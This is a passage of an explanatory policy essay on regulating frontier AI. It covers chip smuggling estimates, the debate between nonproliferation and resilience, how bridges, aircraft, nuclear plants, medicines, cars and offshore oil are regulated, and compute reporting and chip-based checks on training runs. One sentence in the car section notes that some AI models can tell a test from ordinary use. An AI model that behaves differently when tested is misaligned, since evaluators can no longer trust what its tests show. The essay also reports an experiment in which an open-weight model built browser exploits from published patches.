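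Epoch AI's researchers estimated the figure in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Then they estimated the size of the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first method depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and about nine-tenths of the alleged chips come from two cases. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded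 not guilty.

An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was lower. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would account for between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China added for training that year.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the people who move them risk prison. A Chinese company can often avoid the markup and the legal risk by renting chips in a data centre outside China, which is generally legal, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling defeats export controls and any other rule that relies on knowing who owns the chips. But the controls have made computing power more expensive for Chinese developers, and they may be one reason China has so much less of it than the United States. American companies' greater spending is another reason, and the figures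 do not separate the two effects.

### Chokepoints or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think leaks like these are inevitable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights.

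Critics argue that restrictions on AI training are infeasible because the knowledge is already public. Governments and rich companies can easily afford training, better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else, and criminals ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres, and governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions to keep them effective.

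Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, society has no other defence. They argue that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could infect vast numbers of them.

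Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since governments have managed to slow their spread. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is physically hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent. They instead compare AI to encryption software. The US government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is useful but favors their case, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that writes exploits helps attackers as well as defenders.

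Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. To defend against hacking, governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward experts who report flaws. To defend against biological weapons, they would tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which the two wrote with Rishi Bommasani, announces a research organisation with resilience at the centre of its agenda. The three call resilience the most neglected defence, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

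They do not oppose regulation, and their list of measures includes transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also admit that resilience is difficult, because it needs many agencies to work together and the US government is bad at that.

Thompson disagrees because he thinks even the companies that build AI cannot predict what dangers will emerge, so governments must be able to stop the sale of products that are too dangerous. It is hard to prepare hospitals or power grids for a threat nobody has foreseen. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and considers better governance urgent.

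Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can adapt as fast as attackers, and an experiment by Epoch AI is troubling for both sides. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. No restriction on American companies would have prevented this. But patching software is one of the main tools of resilience, and here the model used the patches to find where to attack. Developers therefore need to deliver fixes almost as soon as they publish them.

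In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after a wave of critical flaws came to light in October. He thinks the cyber risks of AI have started to materialise, though he sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

### Why the frontier is harder to evade

Supporters of rules on developers reply that AI does have a chokepoint. A handful of firms control the supply of advanced chips, and only a few developers can pay for a frontier training run, so a regulator can identify all of these companies.

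Narayanan and Kapoor are right that costs fall, but only for reaching a given level of ability. The newest models still need more computing power than almost anyone has, and leading companies keep adding to theirs. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. A rule on frontier developers can therefore cover each new ability when it first appears, but it stops controlling that ability some months later, when an open-weight model catches up.

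Those months can be worth a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new closed model finds security flaws in common software. If criminals could use it from the first day, they would at first do $100 million of damage a month. Defenders also have the model and fix a tenth of the original flaws each month, so the damage falls and stops after ten months. Now suppose a rule requires the developer to check its customers and refuse criminal requests, but an open-weight model with the same ability comes out after four months.

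| Situation | Total damage |
|---|---|
| No rule | $500 million |
| A rule that nobody evades for the first four months | $180 million |
| The same rule, but a quarter of criminals evade it from the first day | $260 million |
| A rule that nobody evades at first, but defenders do nothing until the open-weight model comes out | $500 million |

With the rule, defenders have fixed 40 per cent of the flaws before most criminals can look for them. The damage then starts at $60 million a month and lasts six months. Even when a quarter of criminals evade the rule immediately, it prevents nearly half of the harm.

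The last row shows that delay is worthless unless defenders use it, so restrictions and resilience depend on each other. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Delay also helps less when defence is slow. If fixing the flaws took ten years instead of ten months, the same four-month delay would prevent less than 7 per cent of the damage. When defence is that slow, a government would need a much longer delay than the present lag allows, or a defence that does not depend on the model, such as control of dangerous materials.

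A rule that some people can get around still deters others. Renting a server and setting up an open-weight model takes more money and skill than opening a chatbot, so casual offenders are likely to give up, but a foreign intelligence service will not. Rules on access are therefore most useful against people with little money or patience.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

A rival state doesn't need to get around a rule it never adopted. The US House Select Committee on China writes in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority, and that Beijing wants to control the whole technology partly to strengthen its military. If Chinese developers are only about three months behind, an American rule that delayed American developers by six months could give China the lead. The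 rule might not make anyone safer either, because Chinese companies would soon develop models with the same dangerous abilities and publish the weights.

This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country. How strong it is against other rules depends on how much they delay development. Reporting accidents or publishing a safety plan takes some staff time but barely delays a training run. Amodei's proposed pause between models would be a more serious delay, because it could last up to 90 days, almost as long as the 93-day lead Raschka measured. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Raschka's compares public releases and the American companies may have a longer lead in private.

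The United States also has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and a modest delay would not remove that advantage. Some rules would protect it. The House committee accuses China of smuggling chips and of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Requiring American developers to guard their models' weights and detect distillation would make theft and imitation harder. Export controls are a form of AI regulation too, and many people who worry about China want more of them. The US government has applied them inconsistently. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the previous generation, subject to a 25 per cent charge.

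China also regulates its developers, requiring companies to register public chatbots with the authorities. Its main concern has been political content, and the rules evidently did not stop Moonshot from releasing a model that helps with hacking.

The fear that regulation would make the United States lose its AI lead to China is also hard to reconcile with the claim that developers can easily evade regulation. A rule that American companies could ignore would not slow them down, so it could not help China catch up. A critic can make both objections, but only about different rules.

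An agreement that bound both the United States and China would remove much of the problem, but neither signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France launched in November 2026. Six countries did, including France and Canada. The text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power.

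Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework would address the fear of losing the lead only if the United States and China both joined. Each would want proof that the other was complying, perhaps from the chips.

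## How do other safety-critical engineering fields divide responsibility?

Quartz reported that Amodei likened AI to cars, aircraft and medicines when he called for binding rules on it in June 2026. Governments regulate all three heavily, but in different ways. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the government has approved its design, while American carmakers certify their own cars. Doctors need a licence to prescribe medicines, but chemists don't need one to develop them. Anyone who wants AI regulated like these technologies has to choose which set of rules to copy.

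The table compares six fields. It describes American law, except for offshore oil, where it describes Britain's.

| Field | What the government approves | Who needs a personal licence | Who inspects | Who usually pays after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and bridges | Each design, through a building permit or, for public bridges, the highway authority | The engineer or architect who seals the drawings | City or state inspectors | The owner, designers, builders and their insurers |
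| Aircraft | The design, the factory and each finished aircraft | Pilots and mechanics | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and manufacturers' employees acting for it | The airline, the manufacturer and their insurers |
| Nuclear plants | Each plant | Reactor operators | Government inspectors based at the plant | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners jointly |
| Medicines and medical devices | Each new medicine, and the riskier devices | Doctors and pharmacists | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The manufacturer, or the doctor or hospital at fault |
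| Cars | Nothing before sale, since the manufacturer certifies its own cars | Drivers | A federal agency that tests cars already on sale | The manufacturer for recalls, and drivers' insurers or the manufacturer for injuries |
| Offshore oil | A safety case for each installation | Nobody in general | The Health and Safety Executive | The operator and its insurers |

In most of these fields, the people who use the product, such as pilots and doctors, need a personal licence, but the people who design it do not. Construction is the exception, because its designers need one. An engineer who trains an AI model is more like an aircraft designer than a pilot, so most of these precedents do not support licensing AI engineers.

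### Buildings and bridges

In construction, a state or city adopts a building code, which sets minimum standards such as the load a floor must carry. A licensed engineer takes charge of the structural design and stamps the drawings with a personal seal. The city checks the drawings, issues a permit and sends inspectors to the site. If the structure fails, the engineer who sealed the drawings must answer for the design, and a state board can revoke that engineer's licence.

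Wyoming passed the first American licensing law for engineers in 1907. Swenty and Swenty (2023) explain in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* that the state acted because anyone could draw the maps for an irrigation permit, and the state engineer found most of them inaccurate. Disasters made later licensing laws more urgent.

The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in August of the same year and killed 75 workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, was one of the leading bridge builders in America. In 1900 he had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would have made it the longest cantilever bridge in the world. According to the trade magazine ENR, nobody recalculated the stresses at the time. By the time engineers noticed that the bridge would be 18 per cent heavier than planned, much of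 the steel was already finished, and Cooper accepted the extra load.

UNC Charlotte's *The Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* describes the bridge's last days. A bend in one of the main supporting members grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in less than two weeks. A foreman stopped work on 27 August, then resumed it with encouragement from the bridge company's chief engineer, who had never worked on a bridge longer than about 90 metres. Cooper was in poor health and had not visited the site since work on the steel superstructure began. On 29 August he telegraphed the builder's head office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. The office did not pass on the order, and the bridge fell that afternoon.

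A Royal Commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the builder's chief designer, but it also found that Cooper's record had justified his appointment (Griggs 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*). A licensing exam would hardly have kept him off the project. The bridge needed an independent check on his calculations and someone on site with the knowledge and authority to stop work. Canada still went on to license its engineers. An officer of Engineers Canada cited in Metro US's *The evolving engineer* traces the profession's regulation to the collapse. Most provinces adopted a model licensing law in 1920, according to Today I Found Out's *Canada's Extremely Bizarre Engineering Rituals*.

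In March 1937, gas leaked from a faulty connection beneath a school in New London, Texas, and exploded when a maintenance worker switched on an electric sander. Nearly 300 pupils and teachers died. People blamed poor engineering, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, and that year the state legislature barred anyone without a licence from practising as an engineer. It set up what is now the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors to enforce the ban.

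The other law required gas companies to add a strong smell to their gas, because nobody in the school had been able to detect the leak. This is now standard practice in the industry, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The smell warns people of a leak even when someone has fitted the pipes badly, so it probably did more than the licence to prevent another explosion. The victims' families got little from the courts. According to *New London School Explosion*, few lawsuits came to trial, and a judge dismissed those for lack of evidence.

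The best-known case of engineers losing their licences followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The Missouri Court of Appeals set out the facts in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). In the original design, each walkway hung separately from steel rods attached to the roof. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the change without doing the necessary calculations, and told a technician who asked about it that it was "basically the same".

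The engineers missed other chances to find the fault. Even the original connections did not meet the city's building code. After part of the hotel's atrium roof fell during construction, the owner paid the engineering firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Duncan's supervisor, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the drawings. He argued that each person in the design process was responsible for their own part. According to ASCE (2007), the conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the seal made him responsible for the entire structural design. The society suspended his membership for three years. The state licensing board revoked the licences of both engineers and their firm in 1986, and the courts upheld its decision. ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse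 Investigator and Design License Arbiter* quotes the board's chair, who said that responsibility "was delegated" at the Hyatt "but not really picked up".

The seal prevents a team from dividing responsibility until nobody has it. The same thing could happen when several companies contribute to one AI system. But revoking a licence does not compensate anyone. Popular Mechanics' *The Fatal Engineering Flaw Behind the Deadliest Building Collapse in US History* reports that Hallmark, the greeting-card company behind the hotel, paid $140 million in settlements and judgments, which few individual engineers could afford.

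### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never need a professional engineer's seal. Every state exempts some engineering work from licensing, and the "industrial exemption" covers engineers who work in-house for a manufacturer. Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, says it applies to firms that do not provide a service directly to the public.

Swenty and Swenty read the engineering licensing laws in force in January 2023 in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. They found that 38 states exempt manufacturing engineers and 36 exempt aircraft manufacturers working under the FAA's authority. The number of exemptions ranges from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. In 1978, decades after every state had passed a licensing law, only about 30 per cent of the country's million or so engineers had a licence. Most software engineers don't have one, and the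 boards dropped a licensing exam for them in 2019 after few people took it.

Manufacturers began lobbying for exemptions from engineering licensing in 1940, and engineers still disagree about them. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), argued that removing the exemption would burden engineers and companies without making the public safer. Licensing rules also differ from state to state, which is awkward for a company with factories in several. The National Society of Professional Engineers opposes the exemption in *Licensure Exemptions* and wants a licence for every engineer in charge of work that could affect public safety.

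Swenty and Swenty call the exemption a significant factor in several disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a series of gas explosions in Massachusetts in 2018. The Massachusetts case is stronger evidence, because federal investigators recommended that a licensed engineer seal the plans for gas work, and the state ended its exemption for gas companies. In the Challenger case, engineers at the contractor that built the shuttle's boosters already understood the danger and had warned against the launch, but managers overruled them. A licence might have strengthened the engineers' position.

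Some engineers are exempt from licensing because the government already regulated their industry's products. The federal government began approving aircraft designs in the 1920s, before the manufacturers' campaign, and many states exempt aircraft engineers on the condition that the FAA oversees their employer. New York State's *N.Y. Education Law Section 7208* likewise exempts engineers at utilities if a regulator already supervises the safety of their work. Federal safety standards for cars date only from 1966, so the government may have regulated cars through the product because the exemption left it no engineers to license. But most Canadian provinces have no industrial exemption, and Canada still regulates both aircraft and cars mainly through the product.

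Mass production better explains the exemption. A bridge is usually built only once and can't be crash-tested first, so the public depends heavily on the designer's judgement. A manufacturer can test prototypes, sell thousands of copies and recall them if a fault appears. The exemption matters most where the product is also unregulated, as American cars were before 1966.

### How delegated inspection failed at Boeing

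An aircraft needs three kinds of approval, which Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design. Airlines must then report serious defects, and the FAA can order them to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type.

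The FAA does not have enough staff to do all this checking, so the law lets it delegate the work to the manufacturers' employees, who act for the regulator while the company pays their salaries. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report after two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

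The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, although most did not know that MCAS existed.

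Delegation failed in several ways. Boeing's share of the certification tasks grew from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA was supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical parts for itself, but Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, so MCAS received less attention. In 2016, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns within the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but he did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

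In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the test should have alarmed the regulator, but Boeing had no duty to disclose it. Poor information was only part of the problem, because FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft.

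Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the rules were inadequate. Prosecutors charged one Boeing pilot, whom a jury acquitted. Congress changed the system with a December 2020 law that bars manufacturers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that supervisors who put undue pressure on these employees can face civil penalties.

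The FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing. This is a rare direct comparison of delegated and official inspection. The result is reassuring about production, but Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and the trial did not cover the approval of new designs, which is where the MAX went wrong.

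An AI law that let companies certify their own models would create the same conflict of interest. The Boeing case suggests that company testers would need a duty to report serious concerns directly to the regulator and protection from their managers.

### Nuclear plants, medicines and cars

Nuclear regulators license both the plant and the people who run it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission initially licenses a plant for up to 40 years. The operators who control the reactor must pass a written exam and a practical test, usually on a simulator of their own plant's control room, and their licences last six years. The commission also stations inspectors at each plant. They are the closest precedent for embedded evaluators, the outside safety assessors whom some people want to place inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have.

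After a nuclear accident, the plant's insurance pays first. If that runs out, the owners of every other reactor in the country must contribute, so each owner has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A similar arrangement is possible for frontier AI developers because there are few of them, but an insurer would struggle to price a risk with no accident record.

The FDA approves a medicine on the evidence of clinical trials, usually in three phases with increasing numbers of patients. Congress introduced this system in stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that their medicines work.

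Drug trials in a few thousand people can miss rare or delayed side effects, so manufacturers must keep reporting problems after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Medical devices get less scrutiny than drugs on average, because only the riskiest need full approval. The maker of a medium-risk device can usually instead show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

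Approval can also weaken the other protections. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a high-risk medical device bars most state-law suits over the device's safety. Sacks fears the same outcome for AI. Congress can avoid it by writing a law that keeps both approval and lawsuits. The court allowed far more lawsuits over brand-name medicines, even though the FDA approves those too.

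American carmakers certify that each new model meets federal safety standards and can sell it without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars to test, investigates complaints, and can order a recall, in which the manufacturer repairs the fault free of charge. European governments approve each type of car before sale.

Self-certification is quick and cheap, and it works well when a fault shows up early and a garage can fix it. It would work poorly for a fault that could cause a catastrophe before anyone issued a recall. Official tests have weaknesses too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and some of its managers later faced prosecution. Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, even though nobody programmed them to.

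### The safety case

The North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in July 1988, and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and ignited. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended that Britain rely less on detailed rules, which had encouraged companies to satisfy inspectors rather than study their own hazards. Since the 1990s each operator has had to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough for its purpose. The operator identifies what could go wrong, explains how it controls each hazard and shows that it has reduced the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable. The installation cannot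 operate until the regulator accepts the case. Britain also moved safety regulation from the energy department, which promoted oil production, to its workplace safety regulator.

A developer could write a safety case claiming, for instance, that an AI model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could support this claim with tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or with evidence that its safeguards withstand determined attempts to get around them. The regulator would not need to prescribe a method, so the same rule could apply to several generations of models.

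A company that writes a safety case, the argument that its system is safe, wants to reach that conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The quality of a safety case depends on the experts who try to find fault with it, and few governments have many such experts on frontier AI.

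### Did these rules reduce accidents?

In the United States, deaths per 100 million airline passengers fell by 95 per cent in the two decades to 2018, according to an FAA figure cited by the House committee. Regulation probably contributed, but airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better warning systems and more realistic simulators. The two effects are hard to separate because regulators required some of the new equipment. The FAA also expanded delegation from 2005, while the death rate was falling, so the trend does not show that direct government inspection was responsible.

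Before-and-after comparisons can be even more misleading for cars. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. The rate fell by more than three-quarters before there were any federal safety standards, and by about four-fifths afterwards. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks. Later research has mostly found that seat belts and similar features do save lives, but his objection shows why counting safety features is not enough to establish that standards work.

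Building codes allow a better test, because old and new houses face the same storms. Florida introduced a stricter statewide code in 2002, after Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes a decade earlier. Using insurance data, Kevin Simmons and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the code reduced wind losses by as much as 72 per cent. This is good evidence for a specific technical standard that inspectors can check.

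There is much less evidence for licensing engineers. The differences between states would allow a comparison, but Swenty and Swenty counted exemptions and did not study accident rates. No one can say with confidence how much safety cases have helped, either. British waters had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha before 1988, so the lack of another since then is weak evidence that safety cases work.

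### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

After the Hyatt collapse, investigators could calculate the load on the connections and show that the connections were too weak, because engineers understand how steel fails. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating in advance whether a model will behave safely. Without one, it is hard to write a safety code for models or to say when an engineer has been negligent.

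AI developers also do not specify most of what a model does. Boeing's engineers decided when MCAS should push the nose down, and their mistake was in the design and its assumptions. AI engineers choose the data and the training method, then test the model to find out what it has learned. An engineer who sealed a frontier model would vouch for behaviour that nobody had designed.

Medicines are a closer match for frontier models, because researchers often discover what a drug does by testing it, and regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. But a drug trial tests a stated use, while a frontier model has thousands of uses and users keep finding more. Medicine has a version of this problem too, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not assessed, but doctors are trained and licensed to make that decision.

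AI also changes faster than aircraft do. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967, and Elias notes that such certificates normally stay valid indefinitely. AI developers replace their leading models within months and may alter them in between. Regulators have begun to adapt, at least for narrow products. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices seek advance approval for planned changes, so they don't need a new decision for every update. This works when the maker can predict the changes, which is less likely for a new frontier model.

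A developer can correct a closed AI model for every customer at once, faster than any carmaker could repair its cars. But it cannot recall an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the model can keep and copy it. Approval before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for cars.

Supporters of regulation reply that other fields set rules before their science was mature. The Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge said that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such bridges economically. Brady writes in *The Quebec Bridge collapse* that the American Institute of Steel Construction was formed in the aftermath. By the time of the Hyatt project, engineers could look up ordinary steel connections in the institute's manual. Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, when engineers still disagreed about why boilers exploded.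 That law was weak and explosions continued, but historians credit a stricter 1852 law, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers, with reducing deaths. In aviation, if existing standards do not cover an unusual design, the FAA can write special conditions for that aircraft, and it increasingly does so for software.

Legal scholars have had the same argument about AI. Sharma, who wants AI engineers to be licensed, notes that Bryan Choi doubts whether courts can hold them to a professional standard of care while the field is young and has no agreed standards. She answers that making AI engineering a profession would force the field to develop standards.

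The history shows that governments can regulate a technology before they fully understand it. But bridge builders in 1907 had an advantage that AI developers lack, because they could make up for what they did not know with a larger margin of safety. The Royal Commission said that engineers could already build a safe bridge of that length if they used considerably more steel. An AI developer can cut a model off from the internet or have a person approve its actions, but nobody can yet calculate how much restriction would be enough.

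## Can governments oversee training runs?

Aviation regulators approve a design before airlines carry passengers in it. Some legislators want to intervene even earlier with frontier AI, during training. Training runs are a tempting point of control because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, and they usually precede any harm the model could do.

Training runs also need chips, which governments can count because, unlike data and algorithms, a chip can only be in one place at a time. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, so a rule about them can leave nearly all other computing unaffected. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, so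 its electricity supplier would almost certainly notice.

For some years training was predictable too, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Developers improved their models mainly by using more data and computation in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers found "scaling laws" that relate those amounts to how well the model predicts. A regulator who knew the size of a planned run therefore had a rough idea of how big an advance to expect.

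### How much computation does a run take?

A developer can estimate the computation for pretraining before it starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

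Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is above the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. It is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

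The number of chips determines how long the run takes. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Number of H100s | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
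|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 1,042 | 2,894 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 104 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 10 | 29 |

At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, so nobody would do it by accident. A start-up with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish it. But a developer with 100,000 chips would pass the EU threshold in three days, and newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100.

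### What could a government demand?

The mildest requirement is that developers notify the government. Under the EU act, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required American companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and also covered any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Notification places little burden on developers, but it doesn't stop any training run, and the government depends on developers to be honest.

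Registration would require more of developers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, returns to a plan for a national register that she and two colleagues published in 2023. Developers would disclose the computation, the data and its sources, the number of parameters, their safety tests, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this confidential and would not require a model to meet any standard. The threshold would start just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose that point because officials knew little about anything larger, whether or not the danger began there.

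Buyers would help enforce her register. A business would have to check that a model was registered before paying for it, much as employers check that a new recruit is allowed to work in the country. Foreign developers would then have to register to find commercial customers, and the government could quickly halt sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Suspension would not stop a developer from training the model further or using it internally. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads and runs itself.

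A government can also ask cloud providers to report large runs, which gives it a source other than the developer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring this of American providers with foreign customers. A provider can use the arithmetic above to calculate the maximum size of a run from its usage records, but it often cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, and some of the most important developers, such as Google, train in their own data centres and have no outside provider to report on them.

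### Checks built into chips

Chips could report on themselves. O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms, which they drew from a workshop in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy:

- **Verified reports.** A chip keeps a secure record of its work, so a developer can prove how much computation a run used without revealing the model or the data.
- **Limits on clusters.** Training a frontier model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips. If the chips encrypt those connections, they can refuse to link up in groups above a permitted size.
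- **Location checks.** A chip shows where it is. One way is to time its reply to a signed message from a known server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.
- **Offline licences.** A chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which could cover a fixed number of operations. The owner has to apply for a new one when it runs out.

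Location checks would help against smuggling, and verified reports could let rival countries check each other's compliance with a treaty. Neither requires trusting the developer. But a government can take apart a chip in its possession, and O'Gara and colleagues say protecting chips against attackers with a state's resources needs further research. Chip owners also need assurance that the mechanism will not leak their trade secrets, and developers connect their chips in many ways, so one design may not suit them all.

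Existing chips lack these features, but if computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips made after the rule took effect would provide about half of the total after nine months and three-quarters after 18. A bigger obstacle is that secure chips may take years to design and test. Governments that might want such checks in 2030 would have to fund the research now.

### Permission and the power to halt

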